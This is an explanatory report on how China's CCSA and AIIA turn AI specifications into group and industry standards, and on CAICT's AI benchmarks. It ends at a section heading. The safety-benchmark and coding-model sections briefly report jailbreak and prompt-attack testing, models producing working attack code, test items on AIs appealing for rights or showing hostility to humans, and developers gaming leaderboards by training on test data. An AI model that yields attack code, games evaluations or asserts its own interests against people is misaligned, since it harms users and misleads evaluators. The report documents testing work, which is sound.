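# The China Communications Standards Association and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance as channels for AI standards and tests

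## What are the two bodies, and what can each of them publish?

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) are Chinese membership organisations whose committees write technical documents about artificial intelligence. These documents set out, for example, how to test a large language model or what security features an AI agent platform needs. CCSA, founded in 2002, is the standards body for China's communications sector. AIIA was founded in 2017 and includes companies, universities and government bodies with an interest in AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for telecommunications and most of manufacturing, oversees both. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, links the two organisations. It hosts AIIA's secretariat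 and runs many of the tests.

China ranks technical documents by the kind of body that issues them. CCSA can issue standards that the state recognises, and it also drafts standards for the ministry to approve. AIIA probably cannot do either in its own name, although the evidence for this is limited.

### CCSA and its committees

Until 1997 the Chinese government handled every stage of telecommunications standards, from planning and funding to drafting and publication, and state research institutes led the work. Zhao (2018), in *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*, a set of CCSA training slides, calls this the "monopoly period". Under the arrangement that replaced it, CCSA, an association of companies and institutes, draws up a yearly plan of projects for the government to approve. CCSA then prepares the drafts, and the government approves and publishes the final standards.

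CCSA was founded on 18 December 2002 with the consent of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, and the approval of the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, according to its annual report for 2014, *2014 年协会年度报告* (2020). In a letter in the papers of 3GPP (2003), the international partnership behind mobile network standards, CCSA instead listed its approvers as the Ministry of Information Industry and the Ministry of Civil Affairs. The two accounts are compatible. The approval from Civil Affairs matters for a legal question discussed later, because that ministry registers social organisations in China.

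Only corporate bodies can join CCSA, which Zhao describes as a non-profit society with legal personality. By Zhao's figures, it grew from 35 full members in 2002 to more than 350 by 2017. Equipment manufacturers made up about three quarters of the membership that year, research institutes under a tenth, and network operators less than 3 per cent. The association has never claimed independence from the state, and its annual report describes it as a civil organisation that is government-led, with companies as its main body. According to SESEC's *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026), an MIIT vice minister, Ke Jixin, was among the main speakers at CCSA's annual work meeting in January 2026, and a former vice minister, Xi Guohua, attended as chair of the association's strategic guidance committee. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that European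 institutions and standards bodies fund to follow Chinese standards work, and much of the English-language information on both organisations comes from it.

CCSA works mainly on communications, and its ordinary technical committees each cover an area of technology, such as wireless, transport and access networks, network management, information security, power supply for equipment, or the internet of things. In one project of the wireless committee, TC5, China Telecom, CAICT and two other organisations proposed a standard in April 2023 for connecting satellites to the core of a 5G network. A TC5 working group passed the draft in July 2024, and it was expected to become the first communications industry standard on the subject, according to CCSA's newsletter, *信息传递* (2024). Committees of this kind have produced more than 5,000 industry standards, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization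 System* (2025). CCSA also hosts two national technical committees, and it is the only body that drafts industry standards for mobile communications.

CCSA handles AI in a separate committee, the Artificial Intelligence Technology and Standards Promotion Committee (TC602), which it set up in March 2018. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025) describes TC602 as a "standards promotion committee" that does preparatory research on standards and builds up contacts across industries such as telecommunications, finance and cars. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) reports that by April 2026 TC602 had 14 working groups, and that its vice chair, Nan Xinsheng, was presenting it as a dedicated body for pre-standardization, meaning the research and drafting that come before a formal standards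 project. An ordinary CCSA committee such as TC5 carries a communications standard through to the ministry, whereas TC602 prepares AI material that may become CCSA's own standard or go to MIIT's separate AI committee, which dates from December 2024.

The boundary was unclear at first. Zhao's slides from September 2018 still list artificial intelligence among the subjects of CCSA's ordinary committee for internet and applications, along with cloud computing and blockchain. They also show thirteen industry alliances and forums in CCSA's organisational structure, but AIIA is not among them, although TC602 was already six months old.

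### AIIA and CAICT

A group of institutions set up AIIA in October 2017 to help carry out the national AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, had published earlier that year. Four agencies led the group, according to Luong and Arnold's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021): the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

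Besides its work on standards, the alliance ran training programmes, held 40 conferences in 2019 and organised competitions through which the state steered money to promising firms. The winner of its 2018 medical AI contest received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. The alliance also argued that authoritative third-party platforms, including itself, should lead in setting standards for AI chips, rather than individual companies.

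Luong and Arnold found that 511 of the 567 members named on the alliance's March 2020 membership list were companies. But state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, the highest tier, compared with 19 per cent of board seats and 9 per cent of ordinary memberships. Luong and Arnold infer from this that the alliance's work probably follows the central government's priorities where those differ from the industry's. They had no record of how the alliance makes decisions, but the inference is reasonable.

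AIIA has more than doubled in size since 2021, when it reported about 630 members and 10 working groups. By November 2024 it had 1,102 members and 36 working groups and committees, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024). Of these groups, 11 covered technical subjects such as chips and safety, 15 covered industries from medicine to petrochemicals, and 10 covered special topics such as ethics and open source. In February 2026 the alliance's annual report gave 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The rise in membership exactly matches the 337 new members the alliance reported for 2025, but the same account names only three new working groups for that year, which leaves most of the rise from 36 to 45 unexplained. The alliance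 added three more groups in April 2026, for AI-native technologies, intelligent transport and intelligent terminals.

In 2025 AIIA published 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports. The specifications under way in late 2024 included a framework for benchmarking multimodal models, security requirements for agent platforms, a maturity model for data-labelling services, and requirements for AI agents that do investment research. Many of their titles pair "technical requirements" with "evaluation methods", meaning that a single document covers both what developers should build and how it should be tested.

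CAICT does much more for the alliance than clerical work. SESEC describes the alliance as "backed by MIIT and led by CAICT", and uses the same words for the industrial internet alliance. In practice, the alliance's work can be hard to tell apart from CAICT's. For example, SESEC's 2024 report on AIIA lists six International Telecommunication Union projects as international achievements of the alliance. An ITU study group approved the projects in April 2024, and CAICT had led all six proposals.

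### The ranks of document

Chinese law recognises five levels of standard: national, industry, local, group and enterprise. Local standards (a province's, for example) and enterprise standards (a company's own) matter little here, which leaves three official ranks. The specifications of alliances such as AIIA rank below these. SESEC places them outside the official system but notes that they exist "de facto".

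| Document | Who issues it | Who approves it | How it is numbered | Must anyone follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance specification | AIIA | AIIA | AIIA's own series, e.g. AIIA/PG 0074-2022 | No |
| Group standard (团体标准) | An eligible association, e.g. CCSA | The same association | T/CCSA, serial number, year | No |
| Industry standard (行业标准) | A ministry; MIIT for communications | The same ministry, which then notifies SAC | YD/T, serial number, year | No |
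| National standard (国家标准) | SAC, in most fields | SAC, in most fields; for mandatory standards, generally under State Council authority | GB/T if voluntary, GB if mandatory; serial number, year | Only if mandatory (GB) |

English reports use several names for these ranks. SESEC calls an industry standard a "sector standard" and a group standard an "association standard". The English translation of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the government's plan for AI standards, uses "industry standards" for the former. The most confusing term is "consortium", which has two meanings. Zhao uses "consortium standard" for a group standard, which is official, while SESEC uses "consortia standards" for the unofficial documents of alliances. Readers who confuse the two will misunderstand AIIA's position.

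Group standards are the newest official tier of Chinese standards. In March 2015 the State Council published a reform plan that aimed to cut back mandatory standards and let the market supply more of the rest. That July, SAC chose 39 organisations, including CCSA, to try out group standards. CCSA was already issuing its own documents under the code YDB, and had published 146 of them by the end of 2017. The revised Standardization Law of 2017 then provided for market-driven standards alongside the government's.

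An association can plan, draft, approve, number and publish a group standard without asking a ministry for permission. It then declares the standard on a platform run by SAC, which supervises the overall system along with the ministries. Associations' own rules show what limits remain. The China Information Association (中国信息协会) defines its group standards as voluntary and requires them to comply with mandatory standards. It numbers them with the letter T, the association's code, a serial number and the year. An AI society in Chongqing (重庆市人工智能学会) cites the 2019 national rules on group standards and doesn't allow its standards to conflict with national or industry standards.

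This light control has led to a large number of group standards. SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) counts more than 122,000 from 8,415 registered organisations, compared with about 50,000 national standards. The same slides cite a complaint by Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, that many of these organisations put speed and quantity ahead of rigour; drones alone account for more than 400 group standards. A T/ number is therefore little evidence of quality. The issuing association matters more, and CCSA has an advantage here because, in SESEC's judgment, the government is more likely to adopt or convert standards from influential, state-linked associations.

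Industry standards need a ministry's approval. A technical committee drafts the text, collects comments and reviews it, and MIIT then approves, numbers and publishes it. Some industry standards used to be mandatory, but the 2015 reform aimed to allow only national standards to be mandatory. The market regulator also bars industry standards in its own field from setting licensing requirements, qualifications or approval procedures, under rules that CCSA summarised in its newsletter in 2024.

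Rank alone does not make any of the AI documents in the first three rows of the table binding. A voluntary standard can still gain force in other ways, for instance when a regulation cites it, and SESEC notes that China uses standards to support both regulation and certification. Rank also determines what counts towards official goals. MIIT's guidelines called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026. AIIA published more documents than that in 2025 alone, but as alliance specifications, none of them would count towards the target.

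### Can AIIA issue group standards itself?

SESEC's 2025 slides list CCSA as eligible to issue group standards and AIIA as ineligible. The same slides list the China ITS Industry Alliance, which works on intelligent transport, as eligible, so the word "alliance" in AIIA's name cannot be the reason it is ineligible.

The most likely explanation is registration. SESEC describes the bodies that make group standards as "registered social organizations", and CCSA has had the approval of the Ministry of Civil Affairs since its founding. AIIA may have no such registration and exist only as a platform that CAICT hosts. But SESEC cites neither a charter nor a register entry when it says AIIA is ineligible, and Luong and Arnold do not address the point. These sources therefore do not establish whether AIIA is a separate legal person, and the claim that it is ineligible rests on SESEC alone, a knowledgeable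 but secondary source.

SESEC's November 2024 report seems to point the other way, since it says AIIA "published" group standards on large-model benchmarking and on AI for software engineering. This is probably loose wording. The passage on benchmarking also credits the alliance with industry and international standards, which no Chinese alliance can issue by itself, and the report later says AIIA started its standards on AI for scientific research under CCSA and a national working group. SESEC's later slides say that, in general, an alliance writes the document and an association with links to the host institute publishes it as a group standard.

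If SESEC is right, AIIA's specifications have no official standing until another body adopts them. CCSA is an obvious candidate because it has an AI committee and can issue group standards. Registration would let AIIA put a T/ number on its own documents, but an industry standard would still need a technical committee to draft it and MIIT to approve it.

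## How does an alliance specification become a group or industry standard?

To adopt an AIIA specification, a standards body has to open its own project on the subject and take a text through review. For industry standards in MIIT's field, that body was normally CCSA until December 2024, when MIIT founded its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, and placed the secretariat at CAICT. Some alliance work has also gone through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or been cited in another association's standard.

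### The steps

1. AIIA sets up a working group on a subject, usually with CAICT staff and interested companies.
2. The group drafts a specification, and AIIA issues it under its own number.
3. Members of CCSA, or now of MIIT/TC1, propose a standards project on the same subject. An industry standard gets a project number at this point, such as 2019-1009T-YD.
4. A working group of the committee writes the text, collects comments and reviews it.
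5. CCSA or MIIT approves the text, depending on its rank.
6. The same body numbers and publishes it.

Steps three to six are the same for any standard, whether or not an alliance text came before it. An AIIA specification may give the proposers a head start, but they still have to go through the review.

On 3 September 2026, AIIA founded a committee for AI in film, television and entertainment, which is at the first step of this process. One of its lead companies, 北京此刻文化传媒, promised to promote early research on standards and the drafting of technical specifications, according to 财经网's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026). Shi Lin, who heads safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, presented the work plan and is a vice chair of the expert group. The core members include iQiyi, Tencent Video, SenseTime and several law firms.

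CCSA's draft satellite 5G standard took about 15 months to go from proposal in April 2023 to working-group approval on 9 July 2024, according to the dates in CCSA's newsletter. The ministry still had to approve and publish it. A single telecoms project is weak evidence of how long these later steps take for an AI standard, but it suggests that a year or more between proposal and review is normal.

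### The chip benchmark

AIIA's benchmark for AI chips is the best-documented case of alliance work becoming an official standard, though it did not follow the steps in order. The alliance began the AIIA DNN benchmark in 2017. It tests processors that run deep neural networks, so that buyers can compare chips and manufacturers can show a third party's results. *The evaluation of Artificial Intelligent chips* (Zhang, 2022), a set of slides from CAICT's AI department, dates the first test standard to October 2018. That standard covered inference (running a trained model) on phones and other edge devices. A standard for inference in the cloud followed in May 2019, and AIIA released three rounds of results that year.

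Zhang lists four completed AIIA specifications for this benchmark, along with a CCSA industry standard and an ITU standard, F.748.11. The CCSA project belonged to working group 1 of TC1, CCSA's committee for internet and applications (not the ministry's later MIIT/TC1). Zhang marks the industry standard as released but gives only its project number and an English title, "Evaluation method for artificial intelligence chip benchmark". YD/T 3944-2021 has the same title in Chinese. It appears in the references of *AI 端侧设备算力模型适配测试规范* (2025), a group standard from the Hubei software association 湖北省软件企业协会. The title and year fit, so YD/T 3944-2021 is very probably the standard on Zhang's list.

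| | AIIA specifications | ITU-T F.748.11 | YD/T 3944-2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | First test standard October 2018; numbered specifications 2020 and 2021 | Approved 13 August 2020 | Project number from 2019; standard from 2021 |
| Drafting body | AIIA | ITU-T Study Group 16 | CCSA TC1, working group 1 (matched by title) |
| Metrics | Time, power, accuracy, throughput, cost | Training: time, accuracy. Inference: latency, throughput, power, energy efficiency, accelerator utilisation, accuracy | Not established |

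The alliance's framework and ITU-T's *Metrics and evaluation methods for a deep neural network processor benchmark* (2020) share many metrics, and both cover cloud and edge devices. The ITU text drops cost and adds the share of the accelerator's capacity that a task uses. According to Zhang, the ITU benchmark pairs eight standard models with public datasets, for example the image classifier ResNet-50 with ImageNet.

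CAICT's slides therefore show that the three belong to one programme. They don't show that text was copied from one document into another, and they list no individual drafters. The dates also make it less likely that an alliance specification simply became the industry standard, because the CCSA project has a 2019 number and the earliest numbered AIIA specification is from 2020. Most likely, the alliance's trial standards and test rounds of 2018 and 2019 supplied the common material, and the three texts were then developed in parallel. Both official standards probably derive from AIIA's work, but only the shared programme is documented.

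### Through the ITU, and inside CCSA

ITU-T, the ITU's standardization arm, publishes voluntary standards called Recommendations and offers a parallel route for Chinese AI work. The ITU approved F.748.11, for example, before the matching industry standard came out in China. ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* lists a later Recommendation, from 2022, on measuring the computing power of AI systems, and 2025 work on links between accelerators and on the energy use of large models.

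Study Group 16 approved CAICT's six proposals of April 2024 at a meeting in Rennes. By SESEC's list they covered:

- benchmarks for foundation models;
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers;
- AI agents built on large models;
- code generation;
- resource management on AI cloud platforms;
- the supply of data for large models.

The approved proposals were not yet finished Recommendations, because approval at this stage only allows drafting to begin. SESEC presents them in the context of the government's AI standards guidelines, which call for China to take part in more than 20 international standards by 2026. But the final guidelines came out in June 2024, after the Rennes meeting, so CAICT was not responding to the published target.

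At least one of the six proposals came from work that was also done in the alliance. SESEC credits the code-generation proposal to CAICT in one passage and to AIIA's programme on AI for software engineering in another. The same programme was also working on a standard on development tools at the IEEE, the international engineering association. A company in an AIIA working group may therefore get an official document sooner through the ITU than through a Chinese committee, though nobody has published a comparison of the times.

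For AI for science, by contrast, AIIA started its standards inside official bodies. It drew up a framework for the field and then launched projects on materials, chemicals and research assistants in CCSA and in SWG32, a national working group on intelligent computing. In the same period, the alliance's own working group, with more than 60 companies, was planning AIIA specifications on overlapping subjects, including a literature assistant and agents that do materials research. AIIA was therefore working on its own specifications while related projects were already running in CCSA, rather than waiting for one to become the other. SESEC does not report whether the CCSA projects were to become group standards or industry standards.

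### Citation without conversion

An alliance specification can gain some official weight even if nobody converts it into a standard. AIIA/PG 0074-2022, part 4 of the alliance's method for evaluating large pre-trained models, covers trustworthiness. The Internet Society of China, an association separate from CCSA, built it into a group standard on large models, *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025). The standard's cover has the number T/ISC 0076-2025 and an issue date of 14 March 2025, but the headers on many inner pages still have 2024, so the standard also circulates under that year.

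Because of this citation, a company can't show that it meets the group standard's security clause without working from the alliance's text. The clause requires infrastructure, data, models and services to meet sections 6, 7, 8 and 9 of the AIIA specification respectively. It lists content security as a fifth area but cites no AIIA section for it. The data clauses similarly rely on a second alliance document, AIIA/PG 0141-2024, for intake, preprocessing and management. The group standard classes both documents as normative references, meaning that their cited content is an essential part of the standard. Because the references are dated, later AIIA revisions don't apply automatically.

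China Mobile comes first in the list of 22 drafting organisations, which also includes CAICT, Huawei and Baidu. CAICT's involvement probably helps explain why the standard cites the alliance's documents, but the standard does not record who proposed the references.

No CCSA or YD/T standard is known to have the same title as AIIA/PG 0074-2022. This is weak evidence that the specification has no counterpart there, because in the chip case the AIIA specifications and the industry standard had different titles, and a search for the alliance's wording would have missed the connection. The specification did enter the official system by reference, through an association other than CCSA, and kept its AIIA number.

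### MIIT founds its own committee

MIIT published its plan for an AI standards committee on 1 July 2024. The plan gave the committee five areas: common foundations such as terms and test methods, supporting hardware and software, models, operation and maintenance, and safety governance. It gave priority to the most urgently needed standards, especially those for large models. Under the plan, the committee would work with industry alliances only to publicise finished standards and train companies to meet them. The plan did not describe alliances as a source of drafts.

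The committee held its first meeting on 27 December 2024 and approved its charter, its procedures for drafting and revising standards, and its priorities for 2025. It was the ministry's first standardization committee, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. TechNode counted 41 founding members, including senior staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and experts from companies such as the robot maker Unitree and the chip designer Moore Threads. These members hold individual seats, but organisations can also join and take part in working groups. The committee was still admitting organisations in September 2026, when a Shenzhen internet-of-things association announced that it had joined, as 榴莲 (2026) reported in *【喜报】深圳市物联网产业协会正式成为工信部人工智能标准化技术委员会（MIIT/TC1）成员单位*. By its own count, that association had issued 30 group standards, two of which had become Shenzhen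 local standards.

The new committee, MIIT/TC1, is dedicated to AI industry standards and sits directly under the ministry, whereas earlier projects such as the chip benchmark went through a general CCSA committee. CAICT now hosts both the alliance, which produces early specifications, and the secretariat of the committee that drafts and reviews industry standards. According to SESEC, MIIT/TC1's secretary-general, Wei Kai, also heads AIIA's general group and presented the alliance's annual report in February 2026. The secretariat does not decide which standards pass, and the ministry still gives final approval, but a CAICT team that has developed a test in the alliance no longer needs to take it to a committee run by another organization.

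CCSA remained involved alongside the new committee, MIIT/TC1. Its chairman, Wen Ku, is an adviser to MIIT/TC1. In July 2025 MIIT/TC1 and CCSA's AI committee, TC602, held their standards meetings in the same week, and Wen described a "coordinated preliminary review of standards and a clear division of responsibilities", according to SESEC. TC602 kept its preparatory role, and MIIT/TC1 took charge of writing and revising industry standards.

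### How much has MIIT/TC1 produced?

At the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups. According to SESEC, Wei reported that 88 standards had passed working-group review, 52 were pending ministry approval, 22 were awaiting final approval and 18 were under research. The sum of these figures, 180, may count some standards twice, because a standard that has passed working-group review could also be pending approval. SESEC does not explain how "pending ministry approval" differs from "awaiting final approval". The 52 may have been proposals for new projects and the 22 finished texts.

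The figures for April 2026 use different categories. By then the committee had issued 23 industry standards, and another 261 were either in pre-standardization research or proposed as formal projects, according to SESEC. The 261 can't be compared with any of the December figures, because it includes ideas that may never become projects. The committee had more than 1,000 members, still in eight working groups.

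The number of issued standards, 23, is close to the 22 that were awaiting final approval in December, and many may be the same documents. At least one standard was in both groups, on testing embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines). Its project number, 2024-1328T-YD, dates from 2024, but the committee was created only in the last days of that year. MIIT/TC1 therefore probably inherited some of its first projects, so its output in 15 months is weak evidence of how quickly it can take a new proposal to publication.

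In August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to 新华网's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). Xin did not break the number down by issuing body, so it cannot be taken as a count of MIIT/TC1's work.

### The April 2026 arrangement

At the AIIA plenary meeting in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, TC602 vice chair Nan Xinsheng announced that AIIA, TC602 and MIIT/TC1 would build a "full-chain standards mechanism", in which TC602 does the pre-standardization work. The process began with a call for papers on possible standards. Mature results then either support an industry standard in MIIT/TC1 or become a group standard through CCSA.

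This gives an alliance specification a more definite path than before. AIIA gathers companies' needs and early texts, and TC602 develops them into either group standards or industry standards. SESEC expects the alliance to link industry and MIIT, a larger role than the ministry's 2024 plan gave to alliances. The announcement does not explain how the choice between a group standard and an industry standard is made, which is the most important open point. The ministry's needs presumably matter a great deal, since an industry standard requires its approval. The announcement also did not require every proposal to pass through TC602, so a member of MIIT/TC1 may still be able to propose a project there directly.

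This arrangement is meant to handle material such as the three security specifications that AIIA was preparing in November 2024. The alliance's security governance committee planned one on agent platforms, one on large models used in finance, and one on controlling the security of code that models write. All three were to include evaluation methods as well as requirements or control indicators.

It is unclear what later happened to the three specifications. Some or all of them may be among the 58 that AIIA published in 2025, but SESEC's account of the alliance's annual report gives only the total. AIIA also presented version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a test system for large models, in February 2026, but this does not show that any of the three specifications was finished. If AIIA's members want them to become industry standards, MIIT/TC1 is now the obvious committee, because its remit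 covers AI risk, data security and information security.

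## How are CAICT's AI tests tied to the standards?

CAICT often starts testing before the matching standard is finished. Its first robot benchmark used an industry standard that MIIT had not yet published. CAICT still listed the standard for its AI Safety Benchmark as a project awaiting approval 21 months after the benchmark began. The best-documented test against a finished CCSA standard is about running databases, not AI.

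### Trustworthy AI evaluations

CAICT has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. Its main family of tests is called Trustworthy AI (可信AI). In 2021 the programme had three parts, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions similar to the British and American AI safety institutes. Two of them, product testing and "application maturity", mostly measured how useful a system was, for example how well it translated. Only the third dealt with risk, and much of it concerned content governance. A company can therefore hold a Trustworthy AI rating that has little to do with safety.

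CAICT opens evaluations in batches, and companies sign up on a subdomain of AIIA's website. An MIIT "key laboratory" for AI testing, housed at CAICT, does some of the technical work. In 2021 the laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

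*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that, according to several experts, companies take part largely because a good result helps them sell. A company typically receives a level that it can advertise. When Baidu's cloud business passed CAICT's assessment of knowledge management with large models in March 2024, one technology site's headline began "Highest Level!"

The testers need a document that sets out what to check and how to grade it. This can be an official standard or an AIIA specification, since many AIIA specifications combine requirements with evaluation methods. CAICT's AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), lists 20 priority standards for 2025, several of which would suit a rating. One grades how well an organisation develops and manages datasets for large models, and another sets maturity requirements for operating models. But 19 of the 20 are listed under project numbers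 rather than final YD/T numbers, and the other had no approved project.

A rating shows whether a product meets fixed requirements, and any number of companies can reach the top level. A benchmark compares systems' scores on the same tasks, so a model can drop in the ranking just because a competitor improved. A standard for a rating contains the requirements, while a standard for a benchmark usually covers how to choose tasks, run them and calculate scores, and doesn't have to include a pass mark.

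| Test | Result | Document behind it | Latest known status of the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fangsheng | Scores that compare models | ITU benchmark standard; industry standard project 2024-1334T-YD | ITU text published; industry text still under its project number in January 2026 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | Scores, mostly anonymous | Proposed industry standard on safety benchmark methods | Project not yet approved in January 2026 |
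| Coding-model safety test | A risk level for each model | None identified | Not applicable |
| EAI Bench, for robots | Not reported | Industry standard project 2024-1328T-YD | Awaiting publication in December 2025; probably issued by April 2026 |
| Database operations | A level and a certificate | CCSA group standard | Published |

### Fangsheng

Fangsheng (方升), which CAICT also calls FactTesting in English, is CAICT's general benchmark for large models. It is named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. CAICT launched the first version in 2022 and a second in 2023, both under other names. CAICT developed the version called Fangsheng with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tianjin University and a state laboratory for cognitive intelligence.

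By November 2024 the Fangsheng benchmark had 260 datasets with 5.5 million test items, and more than 60 open and closed models to test. SESEC, which treats Fangsheng as AIIA's work, reported at the time that the alliance had already published international, industry and group standards for large-model benchmarking. At least one of these had probably not been published yet, because CAICT's list from January 2026 still has the general requirements for large-model benchmarks under a project number, 2024-1334T-YD. ITU members agreed in April 2024 to start drafting the international standard, and CAICT now describes it as published and as the first international standard for benchmarking large models. SESEC gives no number for the group standard.

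AIIA was already drafting specifications to extend the benchmark to multimodal and speech models while the ministry's standard for the basic method was still in preparation.

By January 2026, Fangsheng had reached version 3.0 and CAICT had added tests for AI agents. In the results for December 2025, the overall ability of leading language models was 30 per cent higher than a year earlier. Those models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 as well as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, so CAICT tracks foreign systems whether or not their developers apply. Chinese models roughly matched foreign ones on basic abilities but were clearly behind on reasoning. Overall, CAICT found the systems strong in basic reasoning and deep research but weak in autonomous learning and interaction with people.

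These results give a general picture of the field but are less useful for choosing a product, because CAICT's report mostly shows trends and groups of abilities. Companies publicize their own models' results. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?* (2025) reported that the benchmark had covered more than 200 models in six rounds since 2024, and that Baidu's own Wenxin 4.5 and Wenxin X1, which the company has an obvious interest in promoting, led in basic abilities and reasoning.

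CAICT acknowledges that most AI benchmarks still resemble exams, that methods for detecting whether a model has trained on the test data are immature, and that some developers cheat on leaderboards. Standardizing the test method can make tests more consistent, but it can't by itself stop a developer from training on the questions.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT built this benchmark with AIIA's security governance committee and published the first results in April 2024. The full question bank had 400,000 items in Chinese, covering text, images and video. The first round used 7,343 questions in 12 categories, among them personal information, gender bias, dangerous chemicals, violent content and "anti-human tendencies". The round covered eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and Meta's Llama 2.

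Each model received two scores. The Responsibility Score was the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counted refusals as successes, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect Safety Score and a Responsibility Score of zero. The two scores are therefore informative only as a pair. CAICT published them without saying which model received which scores.

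By August 2024 CAICT had grouped the questions under social ethics, data security, and "bottom lines and red lines", which covers illegal and politically sensitive content. It had also added attacks such as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The ethics questions included a group on "AI consciousness", which tested whether a model would appeal for rights or express hostility to humans. It is unclear whether CAICT saw such answers as a sign that the model was dangerous or only as likely to mislead users.

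New results came out every quarter, but the rounds differed too much to be read as a single series. The round for the fourth quarter of 2024 tested seven language models and nine multimodal ones against attacks. The next, published in May 2025, covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. *Abandoned?* (2025), an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, concluded that the benchmark was the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety benchmarks. It also concluded that the benchmark's scope was shrinking, but Ding later withdrew that claim because he had missed CAICT's separate tests of coding models. All 15 models had hallucination rates above 10 per cent in the results reproduced in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

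By January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million test items and over 80 attack templates, and more than 30 companies, institutes and universities had helped build it. AIIA presented version 2.0 the following month. SESEC describes it only as a comprehensive framework built on an independently developed testing platform, and reports neither scores nor a list of changes. Its account therefore doesn't show whether the new version is a large improvement.

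The ministry's standard is far behind. In CAICT's list of priority standards, the entry for safety benchmark methods is marked 拟立项, meaning that a project was planned but not yet approved. All the rounds up to then therefore ran without an industry standard for the method. This let CAICT add new attacks without waiting for a committee, but outsiders have no agreed text against which to check changes in the questions or the scoring.

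In 2026 CAICT also invited companies to register for a wider set of safety assessments, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and published results. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the assessments cover models, platforms, applications, infrastructure and the use of AI for security work. They include tests of AI smartphone security and of how autonomously AI writes code. Because of the certificates, this round looks more like a Trustworthy AI rating than like the anonymous tables of 2024.

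### The coding-model results

CAICT's most detailed safety results are for models that write code. It tested 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It released first results in July 2025 and the full set that November. CAICT made more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages by combining fragments of real open-source projects with 13 methods of attack.

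CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The worst results came when testers described in words the code they wanted. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI:

- non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts;
- 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes;
- models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks.

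When testers instead supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time. The models also made errors when turning code into text, but CAICT judged that this task had less potential for misuse.

These figures are more useful than the 2024 scores because they measure something concrete, and a rate of nearly one in three for non-experts is high. But they cover only open-source models from three companies, and all of those models are at least a year old. Most of the detailed results are also anonymous, so a buyer can't tell which two models to avoid.

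The report that contains them also omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed their importance. CAICT observes that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. It rates loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-low priority because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term.

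The coding test is not known to be based on any published standard. The closest match is the specification on the security of model-written code that AIIA was planning in November 2024. It covers the same subject as the test, and the committee working on it also works on the safety benchmark, but no source connects the specification to the coding test.

### Testing robots against a draft standard

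The link between test and standard is much clearer for embodied AI. In December 2025, MIIT/TC1 announced that its standard on benchmark methods, project 2024-1328T-YD, was ready for publication. CAICT's AI institute and an embodied-AI testing laboratory had already used the standard to run the first round of a benchmark called EAI Bench under the Trustworthy AI name.

The round covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body, and six companies completed it. SESEC calls the robot bodies "ontology types", a literal translation of 本体, the Chinese term for the physical machine. SESEC doesn't give the scores or name the companies. With so few participants, the round is better seen as a trial of the method than as a ranking of the industry.

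MIIT/TC1 had probably issued the standard by April 2026, but its YD/T number and publication date are unconfirmed. ITU-T Study Group 21 had accepted the subject as an international project by the end of 2025.

In late 2024, AIIA's embodied-AI group was also drafting a specification on the same subject, with requirements and evaluation methods for the basic models that control robots. The two texts probably developed in parallel, much like those for the chip benchmark. Testing a draft is sensible because a trial can reveal unworkable tasks before the text becomes official. It also means that the six companies took a test based on a standard that other firms could not yet buy or read in its final form.

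### How CCSA licenses a standard for testing

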